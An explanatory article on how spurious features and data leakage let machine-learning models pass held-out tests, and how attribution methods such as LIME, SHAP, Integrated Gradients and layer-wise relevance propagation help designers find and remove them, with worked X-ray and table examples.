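# Using feature attributions to find and remove spurious features from machine-learning models

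## What is a spurious feature, and why does test accuracy hide it?

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's prediction. Designers use these scores partly to check whether a model depends on something it should not, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. If it does, they can remove the tag from the data and retrain the model. Without such a method, this dependence is hard to notice because the model usually does well on the tests designers run first.

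A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to examples. Each example consists of *features*, the information that goes into the model, and a *label*, the answer that should come out. In a table of patients, the features are columns such as age and blood pressure. In an X-ray, they are the pixels, or the larger things that the pixels depict, and the label might be "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible on a set of examples, the *training data*. A model could do this by memorising the examples, so designers score it on *held-out data*, which they set aside from the same collection before training. *External data* come from a different collection, for instance from another hospital with its own scanners and patients.

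### Spurious features, shortcuts, confounds and leakage

A *spurious feature* is an input feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset but has no stable or meaningful connection to it. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) uses the familiar example of a program that tells cows from camels. Most photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the colour of the ground usually predicts the animal, but it fails for a cow on a beach.

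A spurious feature is harmless unless a trained model relies on it, in which case it is called a *shortcut*. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

A *confound* is a common cause of a feature and the label. It makes the feature predictive even though the feature does not affect the label. In another of Bell and Wang's examples, the range of the tide correlates with the brightness of the night because the phase of the moon affects both. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" for the shortcut feature itself, but the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping the word for the common cause.

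*Leakage* is training on information that will not be available once the model is in use. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) emphasises that this is information about the answer that the modeller could not legitimately have. The best-known case is a patient number that predicted cancer. In 2008 the organisers of the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, gave contestants mammography data from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. The winning team, Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), noticed in *Breast Cancer Identification* that the patient numbers fell into separate ranges. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with 1% of the 414 patients with numbers between 100,000 and 500,000. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases, so the number probably revealed which batch a patient came from.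 A new patient will not belong to any of these batches, so her number will not carry that information.

### Two hospitals and a tag

An invented example shows how a model that relies on a shortcut can pass testing. Hospital A tags all 500 of its X-rays, and 80% of its patients are ill. Hospital B tags none of its 500, and 20% of its patients are ill. A designer pools the images and trains a model, which learns the rule "tag means ill, no tag means healthy". Later, a third hospital uses the model on 500 patients. This hospital tags every image, and 30% of its patients are ill.

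| | Tagged | Ill | Healthy | Correct under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 500 | 400 | 100 | 400 (80%) |
| Hospital B | 0 | 100 | 400 | 400 (80%) |
| New hospital | 500 | 150 | 350 | 150 (30%) |

The rule is right on 800 of the 1,000 pooled images. If the designer holds out 200 of the images at random, they will have roughly the same mix of tags and illness as the rest, so the rule will score about 80% on them too. At the new hospital, the rule calls everybody ill and is right 30% of the time, compared with 70% for calling everybody healthy.

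The held-out score accurately measured performance on more images from A and B in the same proportions, but it is a poor predictor of performance anywhere else. Although holding data out protects against memorising, because the model was not trained on those images, the tag is as strongly linked to illness in them as in the training images. This also affects the choice between models. If a second model uses the lungs and is right 75% of the time at any hospital, a designer who compares the two on held-out data will still keep the tag rule. Delzer and Bender describe this as the usual pattern, in which accuracy stays high through model selection and evaluation, then drops when the model is used where the correlation is different.

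Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.815 on external images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled images. On each hospital separately, the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, which suggests that a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart.

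The Indiana figure is uncertain because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, and hospitals differ in more than one way. A second experiment provides more persuasive evidence. Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on held-out data and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on held-out data and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital more predictive of pneumonia thus lowered the network's score on Indiana patients while raising the held-out score, which is the one a designer would have seen.

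Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from. The heatmaps (attributions drawn over an image) that showed the metal token technicians place on the patient came from this network, not from the pneumonia model. Retellings of the study often omit this detail. Bell and Wang, for instance, describe the pneumonia model as having learned to detect the token. The hospital network was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and it hardly needed the token. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital. The pneumonia model could have used any of these signs.

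Leakage goes undetected on held-out data for the same reason. The pattern in the KDD Cup patient numbers was also present in the competition's test set, so using it helped. One task was to list as many certainly healthy patients as possible, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry. On the training patients, Perlich and colleagues found that models without the patient number typically listed their first cancer patient within about 200 names, while models with it did so only after about 1,100.

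An unusually high held-out score can sometimes be a sign of a spurious feature. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe a contest to detect pneumonia in hospital records, from which the organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes. Some patients had no other diagnosis, so the deletion left their records blank, and a blank record suggested pneumonia. When the team let a simple model treat the number of remaining codes as a category instead of a quantity, its held-out AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.88. Such a large jump from such a small change should make a modeller look for a leak, but recognising it requires some idea of what a reasonable score would be.

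External data are a better test, but they may not reveal shortcuts that work everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that a model may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Such a model could do well at every hospital but still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet.

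### Why models take such cues

Ordinary training rewards a model only for matching the labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that a model learning to tell waterbirds from landbirds receives images and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Water in the background is as useful to the model as webbed feet if it predicts the label equally well, and it may predict better when the feet are small or hidden.

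Which features a model learns depends on how easy they are to learn as well as how accurately they predict the answer. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their data, the true answer is positive when two inputs differ and negative when they match, so neither input is useful alone. A third input agrees with the answer most of the time. The network learns to use the third input first, and exponentially fast. It is then confidently right on most examples, so those examples contribute little further correction and the network learns the true pattern only weakly. It ends up almost always right where the third input agrees with the answer and almost always wrong where it doesn't. This happens even with enough data for the network to have learned the true pattern if the third input had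 been absent.

The proof covers the extreme case, in which examples that contradict the shortcut become vanishingly rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when these examples remain a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the true pattern, without forgetting the spurious one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why the amount of data should matter. It treats learning as compression, where the best model gives the shortest description of the rule plus whatever the rule leaves unexplained. The rule "tag means ill" is short, but it leaves 200 exceptions in a thousand images, or 200,000 in a million. A long rule about the texture of lungs becomes worth its length only when listing the exceptions would take more space. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks moved from simple features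 to complex ones as this account predicts. More images from hospitals A and B might therefore help, because the tag is wrong a fifth of the time, but they would help much less if it were almost never wrong.

A model that eventually learns the better feature may still rely on the shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a mathematical analysis centred on linear networks, reports that shortcut features still have more weight in the output after training than the intended features, even though they predict the label less well.

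### Why the data alone cannot identify a spurious feature

No program can identify the spurious features in a dataset from the data alone. Suppose the tag in the thousand X-rays were instead a mark that nurses everywhere put on images of patients who look gravely ill. Every tag and label would be the same as before, so an algorithm that uses only the data would have to give the same result in both cases. Yet in the second case the tag is real evidence, and a designer might well want the model to use it.

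The same doubt applies to the patient number. Rosset and colleagues argue that the answer depends on how patients came to be in each group. If they were grouped because they had cancer, the number is a leak. If the groups were, say, regions with different cancer rates, and the model will be used in those same regions, using the group is legitimate, although a direct record of the region would be a better feature than a range of patient numbers.

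Statisticians define a correlation as spurious if it is not causal. This definition is of limited help here, because causes are hard to establish from a fixed dataset and a non-causal feature can still predict well. For example, the brightness of the night predicts the tides fairly well without causing them. Machine-learning researchers mostly use other standards. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that 4% used a causal definition. The most common standard, used in 44%, was whether the correlation carries over to new data, followed by whether it is relevant to the task (36%). Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely specify which new data they mean. No correlation holds in every setting, so someone has to choose the settings in which it should hold.

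Some methods search for shortcuts automatically, for example by comparing data from several sites or by looking for small groups of examples that the model gets wrong. Each depends on a person's assumption, such as that the sites differ in the right way or that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real signal. These assumptions are often reasonable, but they require knowledge about where the data came from that the data do not contain.

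### The sequence that designers follow

Designers therefore combine computation with judgement in six steps: they compute attributions, identify suspicious features, test them, remove the spurious ones, retrain the model, and check it. In the example of the two hospitals, they would first compute attributions for a batch of predictions with a method such as LIME or SHAP. If the corner with the tag gets high scores, somebody who knows how the hospitals handle their images has to decide whether that is suspicious. A high score does not prove that the feature is spurious, partly because a good model can also use a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that helps it cancel noise in another feature. So the designers test the suspicion with an intervention, painting out the tag and changing nothing else to see whether the prediction changes.

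If it does, they remove the tag from every training image and retrain the model, since the old one still contains the rule. Then they check the new model, ideally on external data, because it may have replaced the tag with a proxy, a remaining feature that carries much of the same information. If there are no external data, the designers can check held-out images that contradict the rule, which are those of healthy patients from hospital A and ill patients from hospital B. The full thousand includes 200 such images, and the old model got all of them wrong.

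## How do LIME and SHAP assign credit to features?

LIME and SHAP both explain one prediction at a time. They switch off parts of the input in different combinations, record the model's score for each combination, and turn the results into one number per part. Neither needs access to the inside of the model, so both work on any model that returns a score.

The difficulty is that features can act together, and there is more than one way to share out a joint effect. Suppose a model scores X-rays for pneumonia from two features: a hospital's tag, and an opacity, which is a pale patch in the lung that can be a sign of the disease. Each counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent:

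score = 0.1 + 0.5·tag + 0.2·opacity + 0.1·tag·opacity

The score is 0.9 with both features, 0.6 with only the tag, 0.3 with only the opacity and 0.1 with neither, so the two features together raise it by 0.8. Removing the tag from the full image lowers the score by 0.6, and removing the opacity lowers it by 0.3. These add up to 0.9, which is too much because the interaction between the features, worth 0.1, is counted twice. Adding the tag to an image with neither feature raises the score by 0.5, and adding the opacity raises it by 0.2. These add up to 0.7, which is too little because the interaction is left out. LIME and SHAP both produce values between these extremes.

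### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply for inputs close to the one being explained.

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or the *superpixels* (connected patches of similar pixels) in an image. It describes each variant of the input with a mask, which is a row of ones and zeros. A 1 marks a part that stays, and a 0 marks a part that LIME removes by deleting the word or painting the patch grey. LIME turns each mask back into an ordinary text or image before passing it to the model, so the model can use quite different features, such as the lists of numbers that stand for words inside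 a neural network.

LIME then generates random masks. For each mask, it randomly picks how many parts of the input to keep, and then which ones. A blog post from the project, *LIME* (2016), gives the example "I hate this movie", whose variants include "I hate movie" and "I this movie". The model scores every variant, which usually takes thousands of queries. With 5,000 variants, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a collection of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, while one from an image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

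Variants that resemble the original should count for more. LIME gives a variant z of the original input x the weight

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME then looks for a linear model g, which gives each part a fixed number of points and adds up the points of the parts that are present. Writing f for the original model and z′ for the mask that produced z, the error of g is the weighted squared loss

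L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

summed over all the variants. A linear model with hundreds of non-zero weights would be hard to read, so the full objective adds a penalty Ω(g) for complexity:

ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

In the published version, Ω is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of K parts would take too long, so LIME chooses the parts with lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero. It then fits the weights of those parts by ordinary least squares. These weights are the attributions.

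The X-ray example has only four masks, so sampling is unnecessary. If each missing feature halves a mask's weight, the best linear fit with a constant term is 0.056 + 0.567·tag + 0.267·opacity.

| Tag | Opacity | Model's score | Weight | LIME's linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.322 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.056 |

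The tag's score of 0.567 is the 0.5 that it adds on its own plus two thirds of the joint 0.1. The fraction is two thirds because the masks with the opacity present carry 1.5 of the total weight of 2.25. A different σ would therefore give different scores. If the weights fell off very steeply, the scores would approach 0.6 for the tag and 0.3 for the opacity, which are the effects of removing each feature from the full image. If all four masks had equal weight, the scores would be 0.55 and 0.25.

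A designer can read LIME's weights as rough predictions of how the model's output would change if parts of the input were removed. The blog post describes a model that sorts newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity. The model gave one message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and LIME gave the words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the actual result was close to that.

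Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models whose important features they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions (a type of linear model) to classify product reviews, with each model using at most ten words for any one review. On average, LIME's explanations included more than 90% of the words that the models had used. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the models were simple and LIME switched on and off the same words that the models used.

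The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so an explanation based on the presence or absence of patches cannot describe it. LIME would still return a weight for each patch, and a designer might conclude that the model had recognised something in the highest-weighted patches. A scanner that makes all of one hospital's X-rays slightly darker would cause the same problem.

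A linear fit can also be poor because the model is too nonlinear even close to the input. This problem is easier to notice, because LIME can report how closely the fitted scores match the model's scores on the variants.

### SHAP: an average over orderings

SHAP's rule for sharing credit comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide their joint earnings when each had contributed differently. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies his answer to predictions, treating the features as the players and the model's score as their earnings.

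To compute Shapley values, we start with every feature absent and add them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for how much the score changes when it is added. That change depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. In the X-ray example, the tag raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6 if it is added first and from 0.3 to 0.9 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average of 0.5 and 0.6, which is 0.55. The opacity adds 0.2 if it is added first and 0.3 if it is added second, so it gets 0.25.

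In general, let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present, and let M be the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change that i makes when it joins S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the tag can join either the empty set or the opacity, and each case has a share of one half.

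Lundberg and Lee give three properties that an attribution should have:

- *Local accuracy* means that the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction. In the example, 0.1 + 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.9. LIME's fit adds up to 0.889.
- *Missingness* means that a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- *Consistency* means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever else is present, the feature's score does not fall.

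Some attribution methods lack consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) give an example in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. One decision tree predicts a disease score of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else. A second tree makes the same predictions, except that a cough always adds 10. An older method follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average score at its branch. The first tree branches on fever and then on cough. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, a patient with both gets 20 points for the fever and 40 for the cough. The second tree branches on cough first, and the cough gets only 25 points, even though this tree relies on it more. The cough's Shapley value, by contrast, rises from 30 to 35.

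Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores with all three properties, once we define what it means for a feature to be missing. The reason is easier to see from Shapley's original conditions, which the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists. The scores must add up to the total. A feature that never makes a difference must score zero, and two interchangeable features must get equal scores. If a model is a sum of simpler models, each feature's score must be the sum of its scores in those models.

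These conditions allow only one way to divide the credit in the X-ray example. The term 0.5·tag involves only the tag, so the tag gets all of it, and the opacity likewise gets all of 0.2·opacity. The two features are interchangeable in 0.1·tag·opacity, so each gets 0.05. The totals are 0.55 for the tag and 0.25 for the opacity, as before. Any table of scores for combinations of features can be broken down into terms like these, so the same argument works in general.

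The proof is a good reason to use SHAP if you want these properties, but splitting the joint effect equally is still a convention. People seem to find it natural, though that does not make SHAP any better at finding a shortcut. When Lundberg, Erion and Lee asked 34 people to divide the credit between fever and cough in the first tree, an equal split was the most common answer.

### Kernel SHAP

The formula requires the model's score for every combination of features. There are about a million combinations of 20 features, and the number doubles with each further feature. *Kernel SHAP*, also from Lundberg and Lee, estimates the values from a sample of combinations. It fits a linear model to masked inputs, as LIME does, but it drops the complexity penalty and replaces the distance-based weights with

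π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of features that are present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of masks with that many features present. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the masks with these weights gives exactly the Shapley values.

SHAP gives infinite weight to the full mask and the empty one, which forces the linear model to match the original model's score on both. Among the other masks, it gives the most weight to those with almost every feature present or almost every feature absent. These masks show most clearly what a feature does on its own and what it adds to all the others. With ten features, a mask with one or nine present has a weight of 0.1, and a mask with five present has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights, by contrast, keep falling as more of the input is removed.

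In the X-ray example, the infinite weights fix the starting value at 0.1 and the sum of the two scores at 0.8. Fitting the tag-only mask exactly would require a score of 0.5 for the tag. Fitting the opacity-only mask exactly would require a score of 0.2 for the opacity, which would leave 0.6 for the tag. These two masks have equal weights, so the best fit gives the tag the average of 0.5 and 0.6, which is 0.55.

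Lundberg, Erion and Lee's *TreeSHAP* computes exact SHAP values for models made of decision trees without going through every combination of features. It takes 0.08 seconds to explain a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features.

### What counts as absent

Most models cannot accept an input with a piece missing, so something has to take its place. This is the baseline. It may be a single reference input, such as a black image, or a set of background data from which the method draws replacement values and averages the results. (The replacements can either ignore the features that remain or be typical of inputs that have them, and the two choices give different scores when features are correlated.)

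So far, the baseline in the X-ray example has been an image with neither feature. Suppose it is instead a tagged image without an opacity, which the model scores at 0.6. The tag is now the same in the input and the baseline, so replacing it changes nothing and its attribution is zero. The opacity's attribution is 0.3. If the background data consist of one tagged and one untagged image, neither with an opacity, each feature's attribution is the average of its attributions in the two cases.

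| Baseline | Baseline score | Tag | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Tag only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| One image of each kind | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The model and the X-ray are the same in all three rows, and each row adds up correctly. SHAP scores account for the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the baseline, so they cannot reveal a feature that both have. At the third hospital in the previous section, every X-ray has a tag. A designer who used that hospital's images as background data would get a score of zero for the tag on every image, even though the model was relying on it. The background data need to include images without the shortcut feature, which is hard to ensure before anyone suspects it.

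### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation

Masking is slow for large images. If each pixel is a feature, even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Designers who have access to a neural network can use its internal calculations instead. A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing negative totals with zero.

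A pixel's *gradient* is how fast the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the pixels, which can then be shown as a heatmap. In the X-ray example, if the tag and the opacity could fade in gradually from 0 to 1, the gradients at the full image would be 0.6 for the tag and 0.3 for the opacity. Gradient heatmaps tend to be speckled with isolated bright pixels that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that much of this was meaningless local variation, because gradients could change sharply between two images that looked identical. Their method, *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradients from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. They recommended noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and found little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training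 Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50, with noise of 5–20%. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the heatmaps with, so they judged them by eye. The smoother heatmaps are easier to read but may not describe the network more accurately.

Gradients have a more serious weakness. If a network is already certain because of a tag, making the tag slightly fainter may not change the score, so the gradient there can be close to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a function of one input that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Their method, *Integrated Gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x,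 and multiplies it by the distance that the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (average of the gradient for feature i along the line from x′ to x)

In the example, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives the correct credit of 1. The feature scores always add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the input and its prediction for the baseline. A designer approximates the average using the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line, then checks that the scores add up to about that difference.

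For the X-ray example, Integrated Gradients gives 0.55 and 0.25, the same as SHAP, but the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both. For inputs of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first, while Shapley values give each input half. The researchers call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. For pictures, they usually use a black image as the baseline. A pixel that is black in the input matches this baseline, so its score is exactly zero. A black marker on an X-ray would therefore get no credit, however much the network relied on it.

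*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the score itself and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced it, call the amount that each neuron holds its relevance, and they require the total to be the same at every layer. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

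Rᵢ = Σ Rⱼ · (contribution of i to j) / (total contributions to j)

where the sum covers all the neurons j that i feeds into. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.9 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.3. If they contributed 3 and −1, they receive 1.35 and −0.45, so evidence against the answer shows up as a negative number. As Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, this accounts for the score itself, whereas a gradient describes how the score would vary nearby.

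Bach and colleagues show that a rule could keep the total constant and still produce a misleading heatmap, labelling every input as evidence for the answer, even those that counted against it. LRP's basic rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel out, because it divides by their total. The usual remedy is to add a small number to the total, although *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that this number absorbs some of the relevance, as do the neurons' constant terms. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input, because it depends on how the network does the calculation.

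LRP also needs a suitable rule for each kind of calculation in a network. The basic rule does not preserve total relevance in transformers, the networks behind most current language models, because they combine information using weights that depend on the input. Some newer versions of LRP treat those weights as fixed when passing relevance back, while others also pass relevance through the calculation of the weights. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) wrote rules for 47 basic operations instead of for whole layers, and these covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 networks. *HiLRP* (2026) adds rules for image transformers that merge neighbouring patches. LRP can therefore still be used on modern networks, but it takes more care to set up than a gradient.

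### From single predictions to the whole model

A designer who wants to know whether a model relies on a tag needs a summary of the explanations, because there can be too many to read one by one. With SHAP, the usual summary is the average size of each feature's scores over many inputs, ignoring their sign. *Intelligent Prediction Platform for Sepsis Risk Based on Real-Time Dynamic Temporal Features* uses this average to rank the 24 features in a model that predicts sepsis.

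Ignoring the sign is important when averaging attributions across images, because positive and negative values can cancel out. Suppose half of a hospital group's X-rays have a tag, and the tag adds 0.5 to the model's score whatever else the image shows. Measured against the average image, the tag's attribution is +0.25 where it is present and −0.25 where it is absent. These attributions average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.25.

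Software for tree models often ranks features by how often the trees branch on them, or by how much those branches reduced training error. Lundberg, Erion and Lee found that both measures failed to rank cough above fever in the second of their two trees, where cough has the larger effect. Ranking by the average size of the SHAP values put cough first, as did a simpler method that shuffles a feature's values among the patients and measures how much the model's errors increase.

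An average can still hide a shortcut that a model rarely uses. If the same tag appeared on only one X-ray in a hundred, the average size of its attribution would be about 0.01, the same as for a feature that appears on half the images and adds just 0.02 each time. The tag would rank near the bottom, even though it would determine many of the predictions for the X-rays that had it.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the designer a small set of individual explanations that covers as many important features as possible. Their method, *submodular pick*, starts from a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature, which holds the size of the feature's LIME weight for that input. The importance of a feature is the square root of its column total:

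Iⱼ = √(Σ |Wᵢⱼ|)

The value of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. Each feature counts only once, so a second explanation with the same features adds nothing. Finding the best set of a given size is computationally hard, so the method picks one explanation at a time, always taking the one that adds the most value. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible value.

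For example, suppose the explanations for two X-rays include the opacity and the size of the heart, while the explanation for a third includes only the tag. The opacity has an importance of 0.8, heart size 0.4 and the tag 0.6. The first two explanations each have a total importance of 1.2, so the method picks one of them. The other would then add nothing, while the third would add 0.6, so the method picks the third next and the designer sees the tag. The square root helps rarer features, since a feature with a hundred times the total weight of another has only ten times the importance. A rare shortcut can still be left out if the designer looks at only a few explanations and there are many other features to cover.

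Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with simulated users before they tried it with people. They added ten artificial features that were weakly related to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of models whose accuracy was almost equal on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. The simulated user looked at some explanations, distrusted any artificial features in them, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick led to the better model more often than any other method, and its advantage over randomly chosen explanations was largest when the user saw only a few. But the simulated user always recognised artificial features, which a real designer may not.

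Both kinds of summary need features that mean the same thing in every input. Words and table columns do, but the pixels in one corner may show a tag in one image and sky in the next. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that averaging the heatmaps for pictures of ships just highlights the centre of the image, even though the network may use the sails in one picture and the bow in another. Their alternative, *spectral relevance analysis*, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups those with similar patterns. A designer can then examine a few groups instead of thousands of images, and a group whose heatmaps all highlight the same corner will stand out.

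## How do designers use attributions to find suspect features?

For a table of data, designers usually start with a ranking of the columns. For images, they read heatmaps one at a time or in groups that a program has sorted by similarity.

### Ranking the columns of a table

Suppose a model predicts whether patients have pneumonia at the moment they arrive at a hospital. A designer averages the size of each column's SHAP scores over many patients and gets this invented ranking:

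| Column | Average size of SHAP score | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescribed | 0.24 | Doctors fill it in after the diagnosis |
| Patient number | 0.07 | It may reveal which batch of data a patient came from |
| Date of admission | 0.05 | It may track changes in how the hospital collected the data |
| Oxygen level | 0.04 | None |
| Age | 0.03 | None |

The antibiotic column has more than half of the total attribution. Pneumonia is hard to diagnose on arrival, so the designer would expect the attribution to be spread across several measurements. When one column dominates, the designer should check when the hospital fills it in. Here, doctors prescribe the antibiotic after diagnosing pneumonia, so the column will be blank for every new patient and using it is leakage. Dominance alone does not prove leakage, because an accurate laboratory test would also dominate the ranking.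 But a column that staff fill in after the outcome is leakage even if it ranks tenth. In a database of linked tables, such a column may be several tables away from the label, which makes it easier to overlook.

An identifier such as the patient number should carry no medical information, so a large attribution score for it may point to a leak like the one in the KDD Cup data. Text can contain similar spurious features, such as the words "Host" and "NNTP" in the newsgroup messages.

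Dates are harder to judge. Pneumonia is more common in winter, so the month could be real evidence. But the date may also reflect when the hospital bought a new scanner or changed its coding rules. Every future patient will also have a later date than anyone in the training data.

Designers should also look for features that rank lower than expected. A doctor would expect the oxygen level to matter more than the patient number, so the oxygen level's low rank suggests that the model is using an easier way to match the labels.

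Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026), in *AquaSense-ICS*, audited a water-quality dataset that they had built themselves. It combines readings from a small monitoring station with a simulated network of pipes, and the label in its first release rated the water as very good, good or poor. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, predicted this label almost perfectly, with a macro-F1 of 0.997. (Macro-F1 combines how many members of each class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class, and averages the result over the classes. A perfect score is 1.)

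The dataset also contained 20 altered copies of four of its columns, which the researchers had made by adding noise, rescaling the values and so on. The SHAP scores were as follows:

| Column | Its own score | Score including its copies | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 0.116 | 0.216 | 50.1% |
| Dissolved solids in the water | 0.085 | 0.142 | 33.0% |
| Gas resistance of the air | 0.022 | 0.040 | 9.4% |
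| Air humidity | 0.017 | 0.031 | 7.2% |
| Chlorine and turbidity (four columns) | 0.001 | no copies | 0.3% |

Three of the top four columns describe the air above the water. Together with their copies, they had about 67% of the total attribution, while the chlorine and turbidity columns had almost none. This is odd for a model meant to judge water, and a water engineer could notice it without knowing anything about the model.

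The forest had reconstructed the fixed rule that produced the label. That rule compared eight columns with thresholds, and all eight were also inputs to the model. A single decision tree could recover the label from those columns with 99.5% accuracy.

The 67% of importance that went to air measurements is better evidence that something was wrong than the 99.7% that Neji and colleagues emphasise, because the model could have relied more on the water measurements. The 99.7% went to columns that defined the label and to copies of those columns. The chlorine and turbidity columns, which had the other 0.3%, were also part of the labelling rule, so the model had no other kind of input to use.

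When several columns carry nearly the same information, the credit is split among them in a partly arbitrary way. Air temperature's score was only about half of its group's total. When Neji and colleagues repeated the analysis without the artificially generated rows, a rescaled copy of the temperature ranked first and the original dropped to third, although temperature and dissolved solids still dominated as groups. A shortcut that appears in ten similar columns could therefore have ten unremarkable scores. Designers can avoid this problem by adding up the scores of near-duplicates before ranking them.

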